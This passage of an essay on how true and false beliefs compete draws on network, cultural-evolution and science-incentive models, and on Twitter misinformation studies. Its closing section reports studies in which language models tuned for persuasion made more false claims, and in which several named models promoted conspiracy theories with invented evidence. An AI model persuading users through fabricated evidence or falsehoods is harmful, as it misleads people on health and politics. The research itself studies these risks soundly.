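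Coordination can also help rival ideas persist. *Diffusion dynamics of competing information on networks* (2022) models people who choose whichever option best matches their neighbours' choices. It contrasts cases such as VHS video, which drove out its rival Betamax, with cases in which several memes persist together. A close-knit group that values agreement could keep the hidden-cure claim after most outsiders had dropped it, because a member who changed their mind would disagree with their friends.

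Many ideas do not exclude each other. If people could hold both the true idea and the untuned false one without either affecting the other, the true idea would settle at 83% of the population and the false one at 67%. Over half the population would hold both.

However, ideas held together usually affect each other. In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) argues that people filter new ideas by how well they fit the ones they already have, and that beliefs form packages whose parts support one another. His examples include Americans who both accept that humans are changing the climate and favour gun regulation. In such a package, d depends on the other ideas as well as the idea itself. Someone who already distrusts drug companies will probably keep the hidden-cure claim longer than someone who does not, so a campaign could improve the claim's retention by spreading that distrust.

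A false belief that needs a new excuse for every objection may last a long time and then lose many believers at once. Jansson describes how astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of their model of the heavens by adding circles upon circles to fit new observations, until the accumulated additions helped bring down the whole system.

### Weak preferences that always pull the same way

*Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* (Acerbi and de Courson, 2025) asks whether social influence or people's own preferences decide the long-run outcome. In its models, a preference is a small chance, α, that anyone without the favoured variant will switch to it at each step, whatever others do, as in guided variation.

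Acerbi and de Courson combined this preference with two kinds of social influence, following the majority and copying prominent people. They tried each with an either/or choice and with a trait that can take any value on a scale. In three of the four combinations, any α above zero was enough for the population to settle on the favoured variant or, on a scale, to cluster around the favoured value. Prominent people in these models are no more likely than anyone else to hold the favoured variant, so copying them adds randomness without pushing the population in any particular direction. It even makes the population settle on the favoured variant sooner, because the variants' shares swing more widely and the population stays put only once everyone holds the favoured one. If everyone happens to hold the other variant, some people will still switch back.

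The exception is an either/or choice in which people follow the majority. Here each person looks at three others and adopts the variant that most of them hold. If p is the share with the favoured variant, then:

p(next) = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + α(1 − p)

The middle term is negative when the favoured variant is in the minority, because conformity works against it. The share stops changing at p = 1 and where 2p² − p + α = 0, which has solutions only if α is 1/8 or less. With α = 0.1, the solutions are about 14% and 36%. A share that starts below 36% settles at 14%, and one that starts above 36% rises to 100%. If α rises gradually past 1/8, a variant that has stayed rare for a long time can suddenly take over.

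Henrich and Boyd's model of beliefs about the moon gave the opposite result. Acerbi and de Courson attribute this to the model's social influence, which always favoured one view. Real influence is often neither fixed nor random, since prestigious people may hold better-founded beliefs than average, or may be paid to promote a product.

A weak preference can favour either cancer claim, since a steady habit of checking would favour the true one and a taste for alarming stories would favour the claim of a hidden cure. Where preferences conflict, Acerbi and de Courson expect the population to move towards the claim favoured by the stronger preference. An AI system that keeps steering its users towards the same claim would also have a steady influence, even if its effect in any one conversation were small.

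Whether medicine is hiding a cure is close to an either/or question, so the exception may apply. If nearly everyone in a community believed in the hidden cure and followed the majority as strictly as in the model, a 10% chance per step of switching to the truth would leave about 86% of them still believing it. If conformity were only a fifth as strong, the threshold from the same equation would be 2.5%, so a 10% chance would let the truth take over.

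## When competition among ideas favours true ones

A weak preference can determine what a population believes in the long run if it always acts in the same direction. Optimists about competition among ideas think truth gives ideas this kind of consistent advantage. A truth advantage is any gain in spread, retention or correction that an idea has because it is true. Optimists tend to give some mix of four reasons to expect one: false beliefs harm their holders, who then drop them; people rediscover truths that a society has lost; people screen claims and sources before accepting them; and institutions such as science reward those who check. In the model of two competing ideas, harmful errors raise the false idea's drop rate d, screening lowers its spread rate b, and rediscovery and organised checking move people directly to the true idea. Each of these mechanisms can fail while the others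 work, so each needs its own test.

### Errors that cost the holder

People correct their mistaken beliefs fastest when they act on them and soon suffer the results. A boatbuilder who is wrong about hulls finds out soon after launching one, but "a bad opinion can be held indefinitely," as the cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi writes in Cognition and Culture's *Are humans ‘wary learners’?*

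Correction can be very slow when results are hard to judge. European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. Most people recover from a fever with or without bleeding, so doctors saw recoveries after most bleedings, and a patient who died might have died anyway. False cancer remedies benefit from the same confusion. People who took only a herbal remedy and died can't warn others, while someone who also had surgery can credit the herb after recovering.

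The harm from a false belief often falls on people who don't hold it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters lose little by holding mistaken views about economic policy, because a single vote almost never decides an election. A voter who is wrong about tariffs pays the same prices as one who is right. Parents who wrongly believe that the measles vaccine is dangerous put their own child at risk, but they also endanger babies too young for the vaccine, whose parents had no say.

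Even quick, personal feedback favours useful beliefs, including some false ones. A person who believes that every gun is loaded is wrong about most guns but less likely to shoot someone by accident. In Fiji, the anthropologists Joseph and Natalie Henrich found that taboos keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the fish most likely to contain dangerous toxins. Some women explained the taboo by saying that eating shark would give the baby rough skin. That explanation is false, but women who follow the taboo are safer than women who don't.

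McAdams's model leaves out such useful falsehoods, because it gives every true idea a gain and every false one a loss.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people in chains of five to move weights along the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person could see the previous person's last settings and how fast the wheel had gone. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the later participants understood the physics no better than the first ones. In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory. Most theories covered only part of the physics, and people who received one tended to explore only the part it mentioned.

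### Truths that come back

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a true opinion has an advantage because, even if it dies out repeatedly, people will usually rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when it can gain enough followers to last. He called the idea that truth has a special power to survive persecution a pleasant falsehood, noting that the authorities had put down the Reformation many times before Luther.

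In the model of two competing ideas, suppose that the untuned false claim has taken hold and everybody has forgotten the true one. A third of people then hold neither idea, so someone who rediscovers the true idea wins over 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.10 people a week and has a 0.05 chance per week of dropping it. The line of believers that starts with this person dies out with probability 0.05/0.10, or one half, so it takes two rediscoveries on average for the true idea to become established. If the false claim has been tuned for retention, only about 13% of people hold neither idea, and a rediscoverer wins over 0.04 people a week. This is less than the drop rate, so every rediscovery eventually dies out.

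Rediscovery also depends on the evidence still being available. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but they received little notice. Around 1900, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns were able to rediscover them in separate work because plants still inherited traits in the same ratios.

The history of scurvy is less encouraging. After 1795, the British navy almost eliminated the disease by issuing lemon juice. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less vitamin C, but steamships had made voyages so short that hardly anyone noticed. When polar explorers later fell ill despite their lime juice, many doctors blamed tainted tinned meat. Progress resumed in 1907, when two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, happened to produce scurvy in guinea pigs, which are among the few animals that cannot make vitamin C.

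False ideas also come back. Bloodletting appeared in many societies that had no contact, presumably because letting something bad out of the body makes intuitive sense. *Urban Legends and Paranormal Beliefs* describes how urban legends, such as the one about alligators living in sewers, resurface despite refutation. Rediscovery therefore favours truth only where evidence influences people more than intuition does, which is plausible for heredity but doubtful for the hidden cure.

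### Screening claims and sources

People judge sources and claims before accepting them, using mental habits that Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and five colleagues called "epistemic vigilance" in a 2010 paper. They argue that these habits evolved because speakers can often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, listening would do them more harm than good, and our ancestors would have stopped. Since people do listen, they must filter claims well enough to benefit on average. They do this by considering whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and by comparing the claim with what they already believe.

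Even a poor filter can make the share of true ideas much larger if many people apply it in turn. In one of McAdams's numerical examples, only 20% of new ideas are true, and each person who meets an idea gets a weak hint about whether it is true. Given the payoffs in the example, out of a hundred new ideas that people get directly from producers, they keep between eight and nine of the twenty true ones and about nine of the eighty false ones, so 48% of what they keep is true. People pass on only what they keep, and the next person filters again. In the long run, 74% of the ideas in people's heads are true.

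This result relies on the generous assumptions that everyone wants to keep only true ideas and that each person's hint is independent of everyone else's. McAdams notes that if people all evaluated an idea in the same way, such as by looking it up on Wikipedia, their hints would be correlated, and in the extreme case everybody would keep the idea or nobody would. The filter also works less well when there are more new ideas, because each one then gets less attention and passes through fewer people.

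Wariness blocks true claims as well as false ones. Mesoudi describes experiments in which people designed virtual arrowheads over thirty rounds of hunting, and in each round could adjust their own design or copy someone else's. British participants copied in only about 20% of rounds and mainland Chinese participants in about 30%, although those who copied more scored higher. In an earlier version, participants had to work alone for 25 rounds and could copy only in the last five. About 90% then copied the best player at least once, perhaps because the scores by then made it obvious who was doing better. People seem to judge a source well when they can see its results.

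In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier uses evidence of this kind to argue that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He thinks many falsehoods are popular because people can believe them without having to do much about them. In 2016, a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. One believer went there with a rifle, but most did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review online, which is a strange response to such a serious crime. On this view, people use vigilance to protect themselves from claims that could hurt them, and have little reason to use it on claims they will never act on.

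Screening can work in favour of a false claim when people want it to be true. Most people cannot believe something just by deciding to, and need reasons that they and their friends find acceptable. The philosopher Daniel Williams argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that this creates a demand for justifications, which pundits and media outlets compete to meet in return for money and status. Their audience may reject weak arguments for the conclusion it favours but never question the conclusion itself. Competition would then improve the arguments without making the belief any truer. For example, parents whose child has no treatment left are likely to want arguments that a cure exists.

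### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known test of screening for news found that false stories travelled further than true ones, the opposite of what should happen if screening worked well. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), started from stories that six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had rated true, false or mixed. They looked for Twitter replies that linked to one of the fact-checkers, found the tweet each reply was answering, and traced all its retweets. A cascade is one original tweet plus its unbroken chain of retweets. The data cover about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving around 3 million people. According to Science News, the cascades concerned only about 2,400 stories.

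True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of cascades of false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Neither bots nor popular accounts explained the gap, since bots sped up true and false stories about equally and the people who spread false stories had fewer followers. After controlling for such differences between accounts, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

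Novelty may partly explain why false rumours spread more than true ones. For a sample of about 5,000 users, Vosoughi and colleagues compared each rumour with tweets the user had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours were less like those tweets than true ones were. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. The researchers do not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

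The sample might have been biased because fact-checkers choose which stories to examine. Three students therefore checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But these were also rumours, and most true statements, such as a correct train time, never become rumours. The study therefore compares true and false claims that were already unusual enough for somebody to doubt.

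Vosoughi and colleagues had reported that false stories on Twitter spread in cascades of a different shape from true ones, with longer chains from person to person. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. False stories had larger cascades, and large cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

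A difference in infectiousness alone can let false stories produce long chains of reposts that true stories almost never produce, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each post of a true story leads to 0.5 reposts on average. The average cascade then contains 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 posts, including the original. If each post of a false story leads to 70% more reposts, or 0.85, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 posts. Ten steps from the original, the false story has on average about 200 times as many reposts as the true one, because 1.7¹⁰ is about 200.

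In the two-idea model, false stories still have a higher b after the reanalysis, which does not measure d. A related study, *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, found that false cascades lasted about 150 hours on average and true ones about 72. But this measures how long people kept retweeting a story, and nobody knows how long they believed it.

Comparing single cascades may also understate how far true stories spread in total. Each cascade starts when someone posts the story independently, so a story that a thousand people bring in separately from reliable sources may do well even if each of them passes it to few others. A larger fraction of true rumours than false ones had more than 1,000 cascades. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, which Vosoughi and colleagues mention in a note, found that true rumours received more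 shares per rumour. They consider it less definitive because it was smaller and predates the growth in false news after 2013.

*Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports the same pattern on Weibo, a Chinese platform, with longer chains for false news, though the objection about size may apply there too.

### Which stories people pass on

Researchers have looked for the features that make a story spread, and truth is rarely one of them. For *Emotional selection in memes* (2001), Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg wrote milder and more disgusting versions of urban legends. In one version of a legend, a man finds a dead rat in his drink before tasting it, and in the most disgusting version he has already swallowed part of it. People were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions. Websites that collected urban legends also tended to carry the more disgusting ones.

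Later experiments have complicated this picture, partly because passing on a story involves several steps. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes experiments that separate choosing to receive a story, remembering and retelling it, and choosing to transmit it. In one, disgusting content had an advantage at every step. In another, social information did better than information about survival, but only when people had to remember and retell the story. A share button lets people skip that step, so a feature that helps a story spread by word of mouth may not help it spread online.

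*From Storytelling to Facebook* gave the same material to people who had to retell it and to people who only decided whether to share it, with over a thousand participants in each group. Negative stories did better than neutral ones in both groups. Threatening information had an advantage when people retold it but not when they shared it, and disgust had no advantage in either group. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* found strong advantages for survival information and negative emotion, but none for gossip over ordinary social interaction. The advantage of negative content has the most consistent support, though the most shared articles in a three-month study of the New York Times were mostly positive.

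True stories can have these features too. An accurate account of how asbestos damages the lungs is negative, threatening and about survival. Emotion does not necessarily make memory less accurate either. *Disgust memory enhancement extends to more accurate memory but not more false memories* found that people remember disgusting material better without inventing more of it. But false stories have an advantage because their authors are not limited to real events and can make a story as disgusting as the audience will tolerate.

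In *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (2019), Alberto Acerbi coded 260 articles from websites known for publishing hoaxes. Most contained at least some of the features that psychologists expect to make stories attractive, such as threats, disgust or gossip. He suggests treating misinformation as high-quality information, if quality means psychological appeal. Because the sample came only from hoax sites, it cannot show that false news has more of these features than true news. The study of emotions in Twitter rumours compared true and false rumours, and found more words for disgust, fear and surprise in the false ones.

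When people can check a claim, its accuracy should limit the effect of their preferences for some kinds of claims over others. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* starts from the idea that people believe warnings more readily than promises of benefit. It predicts that beliefs about hazards will outnumber beliefs about benefits most clearly in areas such as the supernatural, where claims are hard to test objectively.

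### Sharing without believing

A retweet is weak evidence that anybody was convinced. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed about a thousand Americans true and false news headlines. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. The first group rated true headlines accurate about 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was only about 6 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Whether a headline suited people's politics affected sharing more than whether it was true.

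Pennycook and colleagues think that many people share false headlines because they are not thinking about accuracy at that moment. They messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links from Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites with poor records on accuracy, and asked them to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline. Over the next day, those users shared links from somewhat better sources. Other researchers later repeated a related experiment and also found only a small effect.

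People can often tell true headlines from false ones when asked, which suggests that truth has a limited advantage. A false story that reaches 100,000 people may therefore convince far fewer. But sharing still gives the story more exposure, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that repeating a statement makes it seem truer. The literature review in McAdams's paper also cites a model by Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He in which news feeds give too much weight to viral content. In that model, rational users who prefer to share the truth can still settle into sharing mostly false content.

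### Institutions that reward checking

Journals, courts and newspapers all, to some extent, pay people to check claims that most of us would let pass. This helps where people lose little by being wrong. Community Notes, a more recent system on X, formerly Twitter, relies on volunteers. They write corrections to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* estimated the effect by comparing each post that received a note with a mix of other posts, weighted to approximate how that post would have done without a note. Notes led to sizable falls in engagement. But writing and approving a note takes time, and a fast-spreading post may have reached most of its audience before the note appears.

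Science has an elaborate system for checking claims, but it rewards scientists largely for publishing. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that this incentive can spread poor methods even if every scientist is honest. Laboratories that publish more get more funding and train more students, who take the laboratories' methods with them. Positive results are easier to publish than negative ones, so methods that often produce positive results will spread, whether or not the results are true.

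As evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. It averaged 0.24 for the small effects typical of these fields, so studies missed such effects about three times out of four. Critics had complained about low power since 1962, but it had not improved. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that this is consistent with their argument but does not prove it.

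They also built a model of 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, and a power, W, which here means its chance of recognising a true hypothesis. The rate at which it mistakes false hypotheses for true ones is:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort reduces false positives but takes time, so a laboratory with effort e starts a study at each step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). One new hypothesis in ten is true. Smaldino and McElreath compared careful and hasty laboratories, both with a power of 0.8. The first two rows below are their figures, and the last two follow from the formulas.

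| | Careful (effort 75) | Hasty (effort 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study at each step | 62.5% | 76.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Publishable new results per 100 steps | about 8 | about 20 |
| Share of those results that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes about two and a half times as much. In the full model, laboratories periodically close, and new ones copy a successful laboratory's methods with small random changes. When effort could change in this way, it fell steadily and false results multiplied.

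Replication, in which one laboratory repeats another's study, did not prevent the decline in effort, even though Smaldino and McElreath made the conditions in their model very favourable to it. Journals accepted every replication, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average, but the most successful laboratories were a few hasty ones that had escaped detection by luck. New laboratories copied the most successful ones, so hasty methods spread.

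Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, reply that the model leaves out one benefit of effort. A careful laboratory also chooses better hypotheses, by reading the literature and working out the theory. In their version, the chance that a hypothesis is true rises with effort from b₀ to a maximum of b₁:

P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

With b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%, a laboratory that makes the minimum effort picks a true hypothesis 1% of the time, while one with an effort of 5 does so about 20% of the time. A laboratory already near the high end of effort publishes less if it reduces its effort, because more of its hypotheses are false and it still tests them well enough to reject most of the false ones.

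The population can then settle in either of two states, one careful and one careless, and for many settings a wider range of starting points leads to the careful one. Laboratories still became careless when 25% of all hypotheses were true regardless of effort. Effort was rewarded only when laboratories needed it to find true hypotheses. This version also requires methods that can achieve a low false positive rate. Without replication, and with these values of b₀ and b₁, careful science was stable only if that rate could fall to about 8%. A little replication relaxed this requirement.

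In both models, scientists' honesty is not enough. The models differ on whether being right also helps scientists publish more, which probably varies by field. A chemist who plans a synthesis around a false result will soon see the reaction fail, but a psychologist can build a career on an effect that nobody else's work depends on.

### When truth wins and when it loses

Following the crowd can prevent a better idea from spreading even when people can see that it is better. Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, model a population of N people who choose among many options. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to p^J × e^(βU), apart from random error. Here p is the option's current share, U is how well it pays, J is how strongly people follow popularity, and β is how clearly they can see the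 payoffs. When J is greater than 1, a new option reliably catches on only if it beats the old one by at least:

ΔU = ((J − 1)/β) × ln(N − 1)

With 1,000 people and β at 0.25, the new option must be better by about 14 units if J is 1.5, but by only about 3 if J is 1.1. Doubling β halves the advantage needed. Some copying is useful, since payoffs in these simulations improved fastest when J was about 1.1. The model concerns the payoffs of options, which can stand in for the truth of beliefs only where errors are harmful.

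How visible a belief's consequences are depends in turn on how soon feedback arrives and how easily people can check the claim. Whether people look for those consequences depends on who is harmed by an error and what they want to believe. All four conditions make the hidden-cure claim hard to correct when the person who believes it is healthy and distrusts drug companies.

| Condition | Truth tends to win | Truth tends to lose |
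|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Fast: a badly designed boat sinks soon after launch | Slow or hidden: weak lime juice went unnoticed while voyages were short |
| Who pays for error | The holder: a chemist who relies on a false result gets a failed reaction | Other people: a voter who is wrong about tariffs loses almost nothing by the error |
| Ease of checking | Easy: a student knows how to spell the word that a lecturer has misspelled | Hard: nobody can search every laboratory for a hidden cure |
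| Motive to believe | None: most travellers have no preference about when a train leaves | Strong: parents with no treatment left for their child hope that a cure exists |

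## What happens to accuracy when AI is tuned to win audiences

Most readers can't quickly check a claim about cancer or immigration, so they judge it largely by how convincing it sounds. Several research teams have measured what happens to a language model's accuracy when it is tuned to be more convincing, and they usually find that accuracy falls. If this happens because false claims persuade better than true ones, tuning for persuasion will push models towards falsehood. But if the errors are only a side effect of saying more, developers could remove many of them and lose little persuasiveness.

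### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults held typed conversations with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person of one side of a political issue, drawn from a politically balanced set of 707. People rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the number of points by which its audience's final agreement exceeded the control group's.

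In one form of persuasion tuning, researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would move the person reading it, using 56,283 earlier conversations in which each person's change of opinion was known. The persuading model then wrote several candidate replies at each turn of a new conversation, 12 in one experiment and 20 in another, and the person saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The persuading model's weights did not change. This is similar to a campaign keeping its most shared posts, except that the selection happened at every turn and relied on predicted rather than actual reactions.

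This selection added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, which anyone can download. The effect of the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model from OpenAI. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has little variation to select from.

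The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this made no detectable difference to persuasion. Instructions mattered more, as the researchers found when they randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to offer plenty of facts and evidence, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that campaigners regard well, moral reframing and drawing out the person's own views first, did worse than that simple instruction.

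| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Accuracy rose with size where later training was the same |
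| Knowledge of the person's views and background | +0.4 | |
| Imitation of successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so OpenAI's later training seems to have added more persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in computing power would. The researchers estimate that such an increase would add about 3.2 points. OpenAI has not published what the training involved, and the experiment gives no evidence that it was meant to make the model more persuasive.

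The researchers used one version of GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. But the fact-checkers saw only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 GPT-4o and none with many more than ten claims, so the check is weakest for the long, dense messages where accuracy seemed to fall most.

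When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. GPT-4.5 was one of the largest commercial models, but in one experiment more than 30% of its claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations that used the combination of model, instruction and tuning they expected to persuade best. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved those who had started out opposed by 26.5. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven false claims per conversation instead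 of one, but also about fifteen accurate claims instead of five.

### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested tuning in settings closer to advertising and social media. Writers on AI use "Moloch", the name of a god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children, for competition in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up with rivals. In the study, two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for each task were to be appealing and to stay faithful to the source.

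The model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, played all twenty from short character descriptions, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the writing model on the version that most readers preferred and discarded the other. In the second, text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each reader had thought of the two versions, so that it could learn which parts had worked.

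They then had GPT-4o check 1,024 texts per task from each model for several kinds of harmful content. The disinformation test flagged any number or statistic that the source did not contain. One tuned model, for example, wrote that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The test would also have flagged a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would have missed a false statement with no number in it.

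| Flagged content (% of texts) | Model | Before tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | +40% |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | +14% |
| Elections: added figures | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | +27% |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | +26% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | +12% |
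| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | +9% |
| Social media: added figures | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | +189% |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | −29% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | +16% |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | +40% |

The best-known result is the 189% rise in social media disinformation. The share of Qwen's posts with an added figure rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That is a real increase, but more than 95% of the tuned model's posts passed the test. Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to about 57, even though its tuned posts also became slightly more popular with the simulated readers. The rows on populist language don't bear on accuracy, because populist language is not a kind of falsehood.

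El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Tuning still made the texts more popular and, on average, still increased misrepresentation and populist language. It no longer led the models to add more election figures on average, and on social media three of the four tuned models added fewer figures than the untuned ones. The effect on invented numbers therefore depends on who the simulated readers are, and real readers might respond to such numbers differently.

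To check one result with people, El and Zou recruited forty online, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and showed them pairs of sales pitches by the Llama model, one from before it was tuned with text feedback and one from after. People preferred the tuned pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated readers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent although each person made about 24, so the reported p-value somewhat overstates the evidence. The check also covered only popularity, for one model and one task.

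Judging by these numbers, falsehood could account for only part of the popularity. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the tuned Llama pitches as misrepresentation, so we would expect about one such pitch among the 49 pairs in the human check. Invented content that GPT-4o recognised can therefore hardly explain a preference that ran across the whole set. For Qwen's social media posts, tuning raised the share flagged for added figures by 3.1 percentage points and the win rate by 7.5. Even if each additional flagged post had turned a certain loss into a certain win, more than half of the gain would have come from something else, such as a livelier style.

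### Arguing for true and false conclusions

In the political experiments, each model argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, and on most issues neither side was simply false. Testing whether persuasive AI helps truth more than falsehood requires topics with a known answer, and conspiracy theories come close. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science in 2024 that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they held, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that this works even when people think the AI is human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health despite people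 knowing they are talking to an AI.

Those results could mean that evidence is persuasive, or only that language models are, whichever side they take. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Over four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated its probability between 25 and 75 out of 100. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. A web-connected model used for fact-checking classified about 91% of the theories as false.

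The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had much the same effect and complied with the instruction to promote the theory 97% of the time. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the model supplied invented evidence.

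| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
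| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The researchers allowed every model in the table to invent evidence, except the version of GPT-4o in the third row. GPT-5.2 was allowed to but mostly refused to promote the theories. In 62.5% of those conversations it argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

People in the first two experiments also preferred the model that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose slightly more than that of people who heard the case against a theory. This may be partly because participants had chosen theories they found half plausible, so the model that argued against the theory was disagreeing with them.

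The case against the theories did somewhat better by other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for. Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have misled them, and talked to a second model that rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second, which left people more sceptical than when they started. The person worried about chemtrails ended at 10% belief. But this correction came within minutes and with an admission of deception, which a campaign to spread the theory would not provide.

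The most useful result for developers is that the truthfulness instruction cut the gain in belief by about two-thirds, while the case against the theories remained about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the ordinary version's.

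A model that makes only accurate claims can still lead people towards a false conclusion. In the three experiments with GPT-4o, belief in the theories rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

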